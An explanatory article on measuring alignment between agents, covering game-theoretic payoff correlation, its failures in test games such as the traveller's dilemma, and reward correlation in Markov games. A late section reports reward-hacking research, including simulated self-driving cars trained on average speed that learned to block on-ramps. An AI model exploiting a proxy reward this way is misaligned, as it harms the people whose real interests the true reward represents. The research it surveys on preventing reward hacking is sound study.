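# Measuring alignment between agents: why reward correlation fails and what the alternatives measure

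## What a measure of alignment between agents has to do

A measure of alignment between agents is a number that expresses how far two or more decision-makers, which may be people, firms or computer programs, want the same outcomes or serve one another's interests. The political scientist Robert Axelrod published an index of conflict of interest in 1970, before the problem was called alignment, and economists and AI researchers have since proposed many other measures. In AI research, "alignment" usually means that a system operates according to human intentions and values. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) contrasts this with the usage in research on multi-agent systems, where the word can also mean that a group of agents shares an objective, such as delivering aid effectively. Alignment in this second sense is a relation between agents, including between a person and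 a machine.

### Games, policies and equilibria

Game theory describes an interaction as a game, which has a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions (an outcome). In the best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who picks the row.

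| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Cooperation is therefore a dominated action, meaning that some other action does better for the player whatever the others do. Here that action is defection, which is dominant. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* gives the example of a farmer who does best by growing rice whatever the neighbour plants.

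A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random (called a "strategy" in textbooks on one-shot games). The value of a game to an agent is its expected payoff, given everyone's policies. Suppose Row tosses a fair coin to choose between the two actions and Column always defects. Row's value is then the average of 0 and 1, or 0.5, and Column's is the average of 5 and 1, or 3.

A policy is a best response if no other policy would give the player a higher reward, given what the other players are doing. When every player's policy is a best response to the rest, the policies form a Nash equilibrium. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, describe this as stable because no player would want to switch policies after learning what the others do. The prisoner's dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, which leaves both players worse off than mutual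 cooperation.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning usually face something longer than a single choice. In a Markov game, play moves through a set of states. At each step the agents' joint action determines, perhaps with some randomness, the next state, and it gives every agent its own reward. An agent may see only part of the state. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) writes what agent $i$ can expect over an episode, when the agents follow the joint policy $\vec{\pi}$, as

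$$R_i(\vec{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_i(\vec{a}_t, s_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\vec{a}_t$ the joint action, $r_i$ the agent's reward and $\gamma$ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The sum inside the brackets is the return, and its expectation is the agent's value. A payoff table is the special case with a single state, as *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) points out. If two agents repeat the prisoner's dilemma forever with $\gamma = 0.9$, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to each of them and steady defection is worth 10.

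We can list all four outcomes of a small table, but not every course a long Markov game might take. Whoever measures alignment in such a game therefore has to choose which states and actions to examine, and the score may depend on that choice.

### Turner's question

Two kinds of game have an obvious place on any scale of alignment. In a common-payoff game, all players always receive the same payoff. Zizzo's *Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games* (2004) gives the example of two drivers approaching each other, who crash if one keeps to the right and the other to the left, but neither cares which side they settle on. In a constant-sum game, the payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The lecture slides in UBC's *Game Theory intro* call these pure coordination and pure competition.

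Most games are at neither extreme. In a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, *How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner asked how to interpolate between the two. He wanted to know what information, beyond an arbitrary two-by-two payoff table, one would need to produce a real number for the players' alignment. He also invited readers to explain why the question was ill-posed, if it was.

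On the usual reading, a payoff already contains everything a player cares about, including any concern for the other player. One participant argued that this leaves no alignment to measure in a self-contained, one-shot game. Another held that the payoff table determines alignment. Turner replied that nobody can read alignment off the table without first having a metric, and that players need not choose best responses. The reply seems right as far as it goes. But while an agent may make mistakes in pursuit of its payoff and still have that payoff as its goal, an agent that reliably acts against its payoff gives reason to doubt that the table records what it wants.

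Economists had encountered the same problem. Zizzo uses the term "game harmony" for a property that depends only on the payoffs and has the same two extremes. Zizzo's simplest measure of it is the correlation between the two players' payoffs.

### Three questions under one word

Much of the disagreement in Turner's thread came from participants who were answering different questions.

Whether two agents want the same outcomes depends on their preferences. This comparison is symmetric, so if A's preferences resemble B's, then B's resemble A's.

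Direction matters when measuring whether one agent's behaviour serves another. Turner's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which A always cooperates and B always defects. The payoffs are symmetric, yet A does a great deal for B while B does nothing for A. An agent can even serve another whose interests are opposed to its own. In a constant-sum game, for example, a player can serve the opponent perfectly by losing on purpose. Turner reported realising this only after Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed rating a policy against the best and the worst it could have done for the other player.

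A measure of alignment between agents has to capture how much the group loses because each member pursues its own goal. In the prisoner's dilemma, rational players get 1 each when they could each have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that such losses don't require selfishness, because members of a group who rationally pursue any goals, even charitable ones, may all achieve less than if they had not pursued them individually.

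A low group loss is no evidence of shared preferences, even when the loss is zero. In a constant-sum game, the players' interests are as opposed as they can be, yet the group loses nothing because the total payoff is the same however they play. In a common-payoff game, the players have identical interests, but the group can still lose a good deal if they fail to coordinate.

The older literature has a similar split. Hausken (2007), in *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria*, separates the divergence of two players' interests from "overt conflictful behavior" and faults Axelrod for expecting the first to lead to the second. Hausken uses a game with two equilibria, one preferred by each player, in which a player may lose more or less by holding out for the preferred one. Axelrod's index rises as that loss shrinks. But if the second player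 loses nothing by holding out, the first can foresee that the second will do so and gives way, so no fight takes place. On Hausken's account, the players' interests still conflict even though their behaviour does not.

### Requirements on a measure

A measure of alignment should give common-payoff games the top score and constant-sum games the bottom one, but this rule needs a slight correction to fit another widely supported requirement, that the score not depend on the zero or unit of either player's payoff scale. These are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. Adding 3 to all of one player's payoffs, or halving them, doesn't change what that player prefers, even among gambles. Turner therefore asked for a measure that stays the same under any such change to either player's payoffs, and Zizzo proved that game harmony has this property, called scale independence.

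If a game's payoffs are always 1 and −1, or −1 and 1, doubling the first player's payoffs makes the totals 1 and −1. The game is then no longer constant-sum, although neither player's preferences have changed. The extremes of a measure therefore have to depend on preferences, whatever the units. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024), which studies games that software agents play on behalf of human principals, counts two players as perfectly aligned if and only if their preferences are identical, and as perfectly misaligned if and only if they are opposite. For larger groups, the paper defines only perfect alignment. Perfect misalignment would make little sense there, because if A's preferences are the opposite of B's, and B's are the opposite of C's, then A and C agree.

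If every cell of the table holds the same payoffs, say 1 and 1, the game is both constant-sum and common-payoff. Some participants in Turner's thread wanted to leave its score undefined, and others wanted to give it the maximum because neither player can harm the other. Zizzo excludes the case by requiring that each player's payoff vary at least once. Another participant in the thread suggested that, on a scale from −1 to 1, a game in which neither player can affect the other's payoff should score 0.

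Measures of what the group loses are hard to reconcile with the freedom to rescale each player's payoffs separately. Shoham and Leyton-Brown observe that multiplying one player's payoffs by 1,000 can change which outcome has the highest total. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation has the highest total, at 6. Multiplying Row's payoffs by 1,000 raises that total to 3,003, but the outcome in which Row exploits Column then totals 5,000. So a measure built on social welfare, the sum or average of all players' payoffs, has to assume that one unit of payoff means the same for everyone, or at least assume a fixed rate of exchange between players' payoffs. Sourbut and colleagues accept this. They ask that measures for an individual ignore any change that preserves that individual's preferences, and that measures for a group ignore only changes that preserve the ranking of outcomes by welfare.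 *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021), which grew out of the same project as Turner's question, also lists consistency under rescaling among its criteria, but treats the stronger version, in which each player's payoffs can be rescaled separately, as optional.

The remaining requirement is to separate preferences from competence. Two friends who want to meet but go to different cafés share a goal and get a bad result. A score based on the result would rate them about the same as two people who were avoiding each other. Sourbut and colleagues ask that every level of alignment be possible at every level of capability. They also ask that fully capable agents reach the highest welfare the game allows, and that in a group with identical preferences this highest welfare equal the ideal, in which every player gets its own best payoff at once. The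 ideal is unreachable in the prisoner's dilemma because no outcome gives both players their best payoff of 5.

A thought experiment from Turner's thread shows why a measure of preferences should also exclude power. A person builds an AI system stronger than they are, and each can steal from the other. If the AI steals, it gains 2 and the person loses 10. If the person steals, the AI retaliates and the person loses 100. The AI therefore steals, the person does not, and the AI looks thoroughly misaligned. If the person becomes as strong as the AI, whoever steals gains 2 and the victim loses 10, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If both reason in a way that leads them to cooperate in such games, neither steals. A score based on the AI's decisions would then improve sharply, although the AI's attitude to the person's losses has not changed.

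### Payoffs alone, or payoffs and play

Some proposed measures are game-level and need only the payoffs, while others are play-level and also need the policies that the agents follow. Stavrianos and Turner call these "global" and "local" measures. They also describe a hybrid, which applies a play-level measure to some natural set of policies for each game, such as an equilibrium. Many games have several equilibria, so the hybrid's result can depend on which one is chosen.

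Without policies, a measure cannot distinguish likely outcomes from absurd ones. Stavrianos and Turner found that adding one implausible but hugely beneficial outcome, such as a lottery win, could drastically change their game-level measure, and they consider this a general property of such measures. Including policies, however, makes the measure depend again on competence and power.

Turner, in the thread, and Sourbut and colleagues, in the later paper, disagree about whether a measure should consider how the players act. Turner thought that it probably has to. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best if both go for the stag, and one who goes alone gets nothing. Two possible partners can have exactly the same payoffs, yet one would stay in a successful joint hunt and the other would leave to chase a hare, which hurts both hunters. Turner wanted the measure to tell these partners apart. Sourbut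 and colleagues considered weighting outcomes by how likely the game is to end in them, but decided against it. Capabilities help to determine which outcomes are equilibria, so the weighting would mix capability with alignment, which they wanted to keep separate. Players can also disagree about outcomes that never happen. In their scheme, alignment is a feature of the game and capability is a feature of how the agents play it. Both positions are defensible, because Turner's example is about whether one player's behaviour serves another, while Sourbut and colleagues are comparing preferences.

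### Five test games

Five small games show most of the differences between measures. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs above, the players' interests are partly shared and partly opposed. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each would most like to defect while the other cooperates.

Matching pennies is the standard constant-sum game. Each player shows one side of a coin. Row wins if the sides match and Column wins if they differ.

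| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable, since the loser would always rather switch. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal probability, and each has an expected payoff of 0.

In pure coordination the players receive identical payoffs.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
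| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has three equilibria: both players choose Left, both choose Right, or each tosses a coin. In the third, they meet half the time, for a value of 0.5 each. Their preferences are the same in all three, so any difference in results comes from coordination.

The dominated-conflict game puts all of its conflict where rational players never go.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
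| **Top** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Bottom** | −10, 10 | −11, 11 |

The top row on its own is a common-payoff game, and the bottom row is a constant-sum game with much larger stakes. Top is better for Row whatever Column does (1 against −10, 2 against −11), and Right is better for Column whatever Row does (2 against 1, 11 against 10). The players therefore choose Top and Right and get 2 each, which is Row's best outcome. Column would much prefer the 11 from Bottom and Right but cannot make Row choose Bottom.

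The traveller's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu devised in 1994, has far more outcomes. An airline has lost two identical suitcases, and each owner separately claims a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower of the two claims, adjusted by a bonus of 2 for the lower claimant and a penalty of 2 for the higher. Equal claims are paid as they stand. The full table has 99 rows and 99 columns, and its corners look like this:

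| | 100 | 99 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 100, 100 | 97, 101 | 1, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **99** | 101, 97 | 99, 99 | 1, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **3** | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **2** | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The best response to any claim above 2 is to claim one dollar less, which earns one dollar more than matching it. No other claim earns more than matching. The only equilibrium is therefore for both travellers to claim 2, where neither can undercut the other. If the only choices are 2 and 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the full game, the travellers' payoffs never differ by more than 4 dollars, and both would earn far more by claiming high, yet in equilibrium each gets only 2 dollars. When the bonus is small, people mostly claim amounts much closer to 100.

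## Correlating rewards: the method and its failures

The quickest way to score any of the five test games is to correlate the two players' payoffs. The Pearson correlation, a standard statistic for how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together, runs from −1 to 1. Write $u_1(o)$ and $u_2(o)$ for the players' payoffs in outcome $o$, and $w(o)$ for the weight of that outcome, with all the weights adding up to 1. Then

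$$\rho = \frac{\sum_o w(o)\,\big(u_1(o)-\bar u_1\big)\big(u_2(o)-\bar u_2\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_o w(o)\,\big(u_1(o)-\bar u_1\big)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_o w(o)\,\big(u_2(o)-\bar u_2\big)^2}}$$

where $\bar u_1$ and $\bar u_2$ are the players' weighted average payoffs. Subtracting the averages makes the zero of each payoff scale irrelevant, and dividing by the spreads does the same for the unit. This is why Zizzo's simplest measure of game harmony, which is this correlation, is scale independent.

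In the prisoner's dilemma, with all four cells weighted equally, each player's average payoff is 2.25. Mutual cooperation puts both players 0.75 above average, so the product of their deviations is about 0.56. Mutual defection puts both 1.25 below, for a product of about 1.56. In each of the two cells where one player exploits the other, the exploiter is 2.75 above average and the other player is 2.25 below, for a product of about −6.19. The four products add up to −10.25. Each player's squared deviations add up to 14.75, so the correlation is −10.25/14.75, or about −0.69.

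Other numbers in the table would not have rescued the score. Set the payoff for mutual defection to 0 and call the payoff for mutual cooperation $R$. Let the exploiter get $R + a$ and the victim $-b$, where $R$, $a$ and $b$ are all positive. The products of deviations then add up to

$$-R(a+b) - 2ab - \tfrac{1}{4}(a-b)^2$$

which is always negative. The more the players stand to gain from cooperating, the closer the correlation comes to 0, but every symmetric prisoner's dilemma stays on the competitive side of it.

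With equal weights, the five games score as follows.

| Game | Correlation | Equilibrium payoffs | Payoffs with the highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1 | 1, 1 or 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.99 | 2, 2 | 100, 100 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.69 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Dominated conflict | −0.99 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Matching pennies | −1 | 0, 0 on average | every outcome totals 0 |

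Pure coordination and matching pennies score at the two ends of the scale, as they should. But equilibrium players get only a fiftieth of what they could have had in the game with the second-highest score, while in the game with the second-lowest score they achieve the best possible outcome for the group.

### Which outcomes count, and how much

The formula needs a list of outcomes and a weight for each, but the payoff table gives only the list. Even that list depends on which claims we choose to allow, and this choice can change the correlation. The travellers' correlation is −0.83 if they may claim only 2 or 3 dollars and 0.99 if they may claim anything from 2 to 100, although the airline's rule and the equilibrium are the same in both cases.

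Researchers have made this choice in different ways. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, wanted to test the social intelligence of any agent, whether human, animal or machine, by its performance among other agents. They therefore had to know whether a test environment calls for cooperation or competition. Their "slot reward dependency" fixes the agent under test in one position and fills the others with various weighted line-ups of agents. It then correlates the average rewards in two positions across the line-ups. Teammates, who by definition receive the same reward at every step, score 1. Opponents in a zero-sum game between two teams score −1, as long as at least one match is not a draw.

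This makes the score depend on who is playing. Suppose two agents repeat a prisoner's dilemma indefinitely, and the partner either always cooperates or always defects. If the agent under test always cooperates, the average payoffs are 3 and 3 with the first partner and 0 and 5 with the second, so the correlation is −1. If it always defects, the payoffs are 5 and 0 or 1 and 1, and the correlation is again −1. But if it plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying its partner's last move, the payoffs are 3 and 3 with the cooperator and, in the long run, 1 and 1 with the defector, so the correlation is 1 even though the payoff table is the same. This may be desirable for grading a test, since a reciprocating agent does turn the game into one where the two do well or badly together, but the score then no longer measures the payoffs alone.

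*The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026), which concerns when a group's decisions have the authorization of those they affect, defines the correlation between two agents' objectives only relative to a stated probability distribution over states. In earlier experiments that showed why this matters, each agent had a target level for a resource, and the experimenter set how strongly the targets correlated. Some targets were negative, although the resource could not fall below zero. Agents with targets of −3 and −8 both do best at zero, so agents with different targets could want the same attainable state. Another procedure for generating preferences had a setting for opposition that never produced a negative correlation. Farzulla therefore asks experimenters to check the correlation they obtained, over the states the agents can reach, and not to rely on the one they requested.

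A third choice is to correlate rewards across the steps of an episode. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, had a language model write reward programs for two agents in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where the agents must deliver soups together. The game rewards both agents equally, and only for a finished delivery. This gives them little to learn from at first, so the programs add smaller rewards for progress, which may differ between the agents. Urgun and Gungor's "incentive alignment" correlates these added rewards step by step for each pair of agents and averages over the pairs. The language model receives the result as feedback before it writes its next programs. The procedure selects among programs only by how well the trained agents do at the original task.

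### Harmony scored as conflict, and the reverse

In the dominated-conflict game, Row's average payoff is −4.5 and Column's is 6. In both top cells, Row gets more than its average and Column gets less, and in both bottom cells the reverse is true. The product of the two players' deviations from their averages is therefore negative in every cell, and the correlation is −0.99. The correlation within the top row alone is 1, but it has almost no effect on the overall result because each player's payoffs in that row differ by only 1, while moving from Top to Bottom lowers Row's payoff by 11 or 13 and raises Column's by 9.

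Weighting the top row more heavily helps little. If that row gets 99% of the weight, split equally between its two cells, the correlation is still −0.62. At 99.9%, it is 0.39. The correlation is positive only when the bottom row has less than about 1/430 of the weight. Someone who weights outcomes by their estimated probability can therefore get the sign wrong by slightly misjudging how likely Row is to make a choice it has every reason to avoid.

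A correlation of −0.99 is a defensible description of the players' preferences, since Column's favourite outcome is Row's worst. But it is a poor predictor of how their choices will affect each other, because purely selfish play leads them to the outcome with the highest total reward.

Reward correlation fails in the opposite direction in the traveller's dilemma. Across all pairs of claims, the lower claim, which both travellers receive, has a variance (the average squared deviation from the mean) of about 544, and the bonus or penalty has a variance of about 4. The lower claim moves both payoffs together and the bonus or penalty moves them apart, so the correlation is (544 − 4)/(544 + 4), or about 0.99. Yet the 2-dollar bonus or penalty drives each traveller to undercut the other, all the way down to a claim of 2.

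Raising the bonus and penalty to 50 dollars lowers the correlation to −0.64 but leaves the equilibrium unchanged. In this family of games, then, correlation measures how much the travellers' interests overlap but does not show where rational undercutting ends. Whether that counts as an error depends on how the players behave. People facing a small bonus mostly make high claims, so for them the correlation of 0.99 summarizes the situation better than the equilibrium does.

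Turner had considered payoff correlation before asking his question on LessWrong. In the thread, he agreed that it had some desirable properties but gave reasons for not being satisfied with it. It is symmetric between the players, so in a prisoner's dilemma where A always cooperates and B always defects, it assigns the same −0.69 to what A does for B and to what B does for A. It does not depend on how the players choose, although Turner thought that alignment depends on what actually happens as well as on incentives. It also gives every cell of the payoff table the same weight, so conflict in cells that no sensible player would reach can determine the score.

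To illustrate the last objection, Turner offered a two-by-two table with payoffs of (1, 1) and (2, 2) in the top row and (−0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) in the bottom row. The (−0.5, 0.5) cell is zero-sum, and Row never has a reason to go there. But the table's correlation is 0.93, because the zero-sum cell is the worst of the four for both players, and correlation depends on how a payoff compares with the player's average, whatever its sign. Turner's table therefore doesn't support the objection, but the objection is sound, and the dominated-conflict game does support it.

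Weighting each outcome by how often the players reach it in equilibrium does not fix reward correlation, because it leaves the score undefined in three of the five games. The prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma and the dominated-conflict game each have a single equilibrium in which both players make a fixed choice. All the weight therefore falls on one cell, so neither player's reward varies and the formula divides by zero. Some randomness in play would make the score defined, but it would then depend on which mistakes the players happen to make. In *How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*, Turner eventually accepted Kosoy's proposal to rate a policy against its best and worst alternatives instead.

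### Rewards that arrive step by step

In a Markov game, agents receive rewards in sequence, and correlating these step by step introduces errors that cannot arise in a one-shot game. Suppose two delivery robots share a corridor wide enough for one, and each earns 1 whenever it gets through. If they alternate, their rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1. The correlation is −1, even though each robot averages 0.5 per step, the most both can get at once.

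If the robots are clumsier, they might block each other half the time, so that neither gets through. The rest of the time, one of them, chosen at random, gets through. The blocking lowers each robot's average reward to 0.25 but raises the correlation to −0.33, so by this measure they are better aligned.

Urgun and Gungor trained agents in four kitchens. In one, Forced Coordination, neither agent can reach everything it needs, so the two must keep handing things over and taking turns. Two rounds of reward design raised the average number of soups delivered there from 1.60 to 5.15 per episode. Incentive alignment rose over the same rounds in the other three kitchens, but for Forced Coordination, Urgun and Gungor point instead to a more equal division of the added rewards between the agents. The timing of rewards may explain this difference. If a program rewards one agent for passing an onion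 and the other, a moment later, for putting it in the pot, per-step correlation treats the two rewards as unrelated or opposed, although the first action makes the second possible.

Adding up rewards over a longer period before correlating them avoids the problem with turns, but it requires choosing how long the period should be. Over any two consecutive steps, the alternating robots get exactly 1 each, so their totals don't vary and can't be correlated. Over whole episodes, some with more traffic jams than others, their returns would rise and fall together. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's measure works at this level, since it compares long-run averages across line-ups.

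The score can also change when the agents' aims do not. Designers often add rewards to speed up learning, and one method, potential shaping, does this without changing the ranking of policies. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state $s$, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a long episode these additions cancel, except for a term for the starting state that no policy can change. Urgun and Gungor recount earlier proofs that shaping of this form preserves an agent's optimal policies and, in games with several agents, the Nash equilibria.

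Two passengers ride a cart that shuttles between A and B. Both receive 1 on the way out and 0 on the way back, so their rewards have a correlation of 1. If we add shaping to the second passenger's reward, with a discount factor of 0.9 and potentials of 0 at A and −1 at B, that passenger receives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on the way out and 0 + 1 = 1 on the way back. The correlation over the steps of the trip is now −1, but the discounted value of a round trip from A is still 1, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. Some of the distances between reward functions in a later section remove shaping before comparing rewards.

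Agents can also have correlated rewards without affecting each other. Two farmers in separate valleys who depend on the same rain have good and bad years together. Their incomes may correlate at nearly 1, though neither can help or harm the other. In a one-shot payoff table whose cells all count equally, the correlation is exactly 0 when each player's payoff depends only on its own action and varies with it. Rewards of such independent players correlate only if there is a shared outside influence or the cells are weighted in a way that links the two players' actions.

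Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo describe a related case, in which two agents each solve their own copy of a maze. An experimenter can give both agents the average of their results, or adjust the results so that they always sum to zero. The rewards are then perfectly correlated or perfectly opposed, but neither agent can influence what the other does in its maze. They conclude that correlation cannot detect interaction, and they measure interaction separately by replacing the other agents and checking whether the remaining agent's actions and rewards change. Because a correlation of 0 does not show that two agents are independent either, they recommend first establishing that the rewards depend on who else is present, and only then looking at the sign of the correlation. The maze example is less clear as an argument against using correlation to measure interests, because an agent rewarded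 partly for the other's success has a stake in that success.

Farzulla varies contact directly in an experiment with learning agents, which lose reward in proportion to the squared distance between the level of a resource and their own target for it. When all the agents move the same level, those with more strongly correlated targets come closer to their ideal rewards. When each agent has a private copy of the resource and learns independently, the correlation between targets can make no difference, because no agent's problem involves another agent's target. Between these extremes, the estimated benefit of correlated targets grew with the share of resources that the agents held in common. The experiment manipulated the correlation between targets, which is related to but distinct from the correlation between rewards. Even so, it supports treating common interests and mutual influence as separate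 quantities, of which correlation can measure at most the first.

Reward correlation is undefined if either agent's reward never varies, because the formula then divides by zero. A referee on a fixed fee, for example, has a reward with zero variance. Farzulla leaves such cases undefined and suggests using a distance instead. The problem matters in practice when rewards are rare. In a kitchen where only delivered soups count, both agents get only zeros in any episode without a delivery, so the correlation between task rewards is missing early in training, when a designer would most like to know whether something is wrong.

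### More than two agents

For groups, the usual practice is to correlate every pair and take the average. The bottom of the scale then moves. Rescale each of $n$ agents' rewards to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose that every pair has the same correlation $\rho$. The sum of all the rewards has a variance of

$$n + n(n-1)\rho$$

and since a variance cannot be negative, $\rho$ cannot be lower than $-1/(n-1)$. For two agents the limit is −1. For four it is −1/3, as Farzulla notes, and for a hundred it is about −0.01. The same limit applies to the average over pairs when the pairs differ.

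The same limit appears in research on randomly generated games. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) describes each family of games by a number that runs from −1, where the payoffs in every outcome sum to zero, to $p - 1$, where all $p$ players receive the same payoff. Dividing this number by $p - 1$ gives the correlation between any two players' payoffs, which therefore runs from $-1/(p-1)$ to 1.

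The meaning of an average correlation of −0.01 depends on the size of the group. Between two agents, it means that their rewards are practically unrelated, but among a hundred, it can mean that any agent's gain comes entirely at the others' expense.

Rescaling the average, for instance by dividing every negative score by the limit for its group size, would not recover the information lost by averaging. In a zero-sum match between two teams of five, the correlation is 1 for each of the 20 pairs of teammates and −1 for each of the 25 pairs of opponents, so the average is −5/45, or −0.11. A free-for-all among ten equally matched agents over a fixed prize also averages −0.11, the lowest value possible for ten agents. The average therefore cannot distinguish two united teams from ten agents with no allies. The full table of pairwise correlations can, but it does not give a single score.

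### When an agent optimises a correlated reward

These failures all concern correlation as a description of how aligned two agents are. AI developers also rely on correlation, usually without calculating it, whenever they train a system on a measurable proxy for what they want. The two rewards are then the designer's and the system's, and a high correlation between them looks like a reason for confidence.

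*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes this reasoning precise to show where it fails. It starts from a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour in the environment. The policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less. A proxy reward is "$r$-correlated" if its correlation with the true reward, weighted by this measure, is $r > 0$. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition of $r$-correlation does not restrict how the two rewards compare in state-action pairs that the base policy never visits.

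One of their test environments simulates motorway traffic in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow among many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of the total commuting time of all vehicles, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated as long as the self-driving cars behave like human drivers, because faster traffic shortens commutes. But cars trained only on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which let vehicles already on the motorway move freely and left those on the ramps at a standstill. The true reward, in thousands, fell from −2.28 under the base policy to −57.38, about 25 times as bad. In their four other environments, which included controlling a simulated pandemic and training a language model on human preferences, unrestrained optimisation of a correlated proxy also left the true reward below that of the base policy.

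How far can a policy safely move? Write $\Delta$ for a new policy's gain over the base policy in proxy return, and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ for its gain in true return, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}}{r}$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, quantifies how much the new policy's occupancy measure differs from the base policy's. The numerator is the improvement on the proxy minus a penalty for visiting states that the base policy visits less often.

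If training has raised the proxy by one standard deviation and the correlation is 0.5, the inequality guarantees an improvement in the true reward only if $\chi^2$ is below 1.33. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 5.26. A policy that spends 30% of its time in a situation the base policy meets 1% of the time exceeds both limits, with a $\chi^2$ of at least about 8.5. The theorem also applies only if the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does.

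Laidlaw and colleagues turned the inequality into a training method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), which rewards a policy for its proxy score and penalises it for departing from the base policy's occupancy measure. In the traffic simulation, the best version reached −1.15, much better than the base policy and not far from the −0.93 of cars trained on the true reward. However, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy cannot do.

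Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, made a more pessimistic use of the same information. If all one knows about the true reward is its correlation with the proxy, then any reward with that correlation might be the true one. They therefore train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In the same notation, the true improvement $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ is then at least

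$$r\,\Delta - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta^2}$$

This bound and the earlier one turn positive at the same point, when $\Delta^2$ exceeds $(1-r^2)\chi^2$. The robust method therefore doesn't enlarge the set of policies known to beat the base policy, but it does change which policy training selects. In the experiments, its policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO's and remained competitive on the true reward. The first result is less surprising, since the method optimises worst-case return.

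The new method still requires the user to set the correlation, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for a simulation of insulin dosing. The method also gives no useful information about states that the base policy never visits. No value of the correlation constrains the rewards there, so the worst case is unlimited. Liu and colleagues therefore had to exclude episodes in which a policy entered such states from the evaluation and report separately how often they occurred.

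Together, the dominated-conflict game and the traffic result show that correlation has no safe choice of weights. With equal weights, the score can depend entirely on outcomes that nobody will reach. Weights based on present behaviour leave out outcomes that agents will reach once they have a reason to look for them, such as the blocked on-ramp.

### The case for correlation

Reward correlation is still used despite these objections because it is easy to compute and its extreme values are right. Computing it requires no equilibrium, model of the players or record of play. If every outcome has nonzero weight, a correlation of exactly 1 means that one player's payoffs are the other's multiplied by a positive number, possibly plus a constant. The players therefore have identical preferences, even among gambles. Likewise, a correlation of exactly −1 means that their preferences are opposite.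 These are the conditions that Sourbut and colleagues set for perfect alignment and perfect misalignment between two players. The guarantee holds only at exactly 1 and −1, as the scores of 0.99 and −0.99 in the test games show.

Correlation does not measure how much each agent has at stake. Farzulla points out that two objectives can correlate perfectly while differing greatly in magnitude, which means an outcome that is vital to one agent may barely matter to the other. Any measure that ignores the units of each payoff scale has this limitation, so anyone who accepts scale independence has to accept it.

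Correlation is better at describing many games at once than a single game. *Statistical mechanics of random two-player games* draws the entries of both players' payoff tables from a normal distribution. Changing the zero point or unit of either table makes no material difference, so the only feature of the distribution left to choose is the correlation between the two players' payoffs. As it rises from −1 to 1, the games change continuously from zero-sum to identical payoffs. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) sorted random two-by-two games in a similar way. Games with several stable outcomes, as in pure coordination, were more common when the correlation was positive. Negative correlations more often produced games like matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. In these games, players who learn from experience may cycle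 without settling.

These are tendencies across thousands of tables, and a single table can be an exception. A tendency may be enough for someone who needs to generate varied training environments, or to sort a large collection before examining any of it closely.

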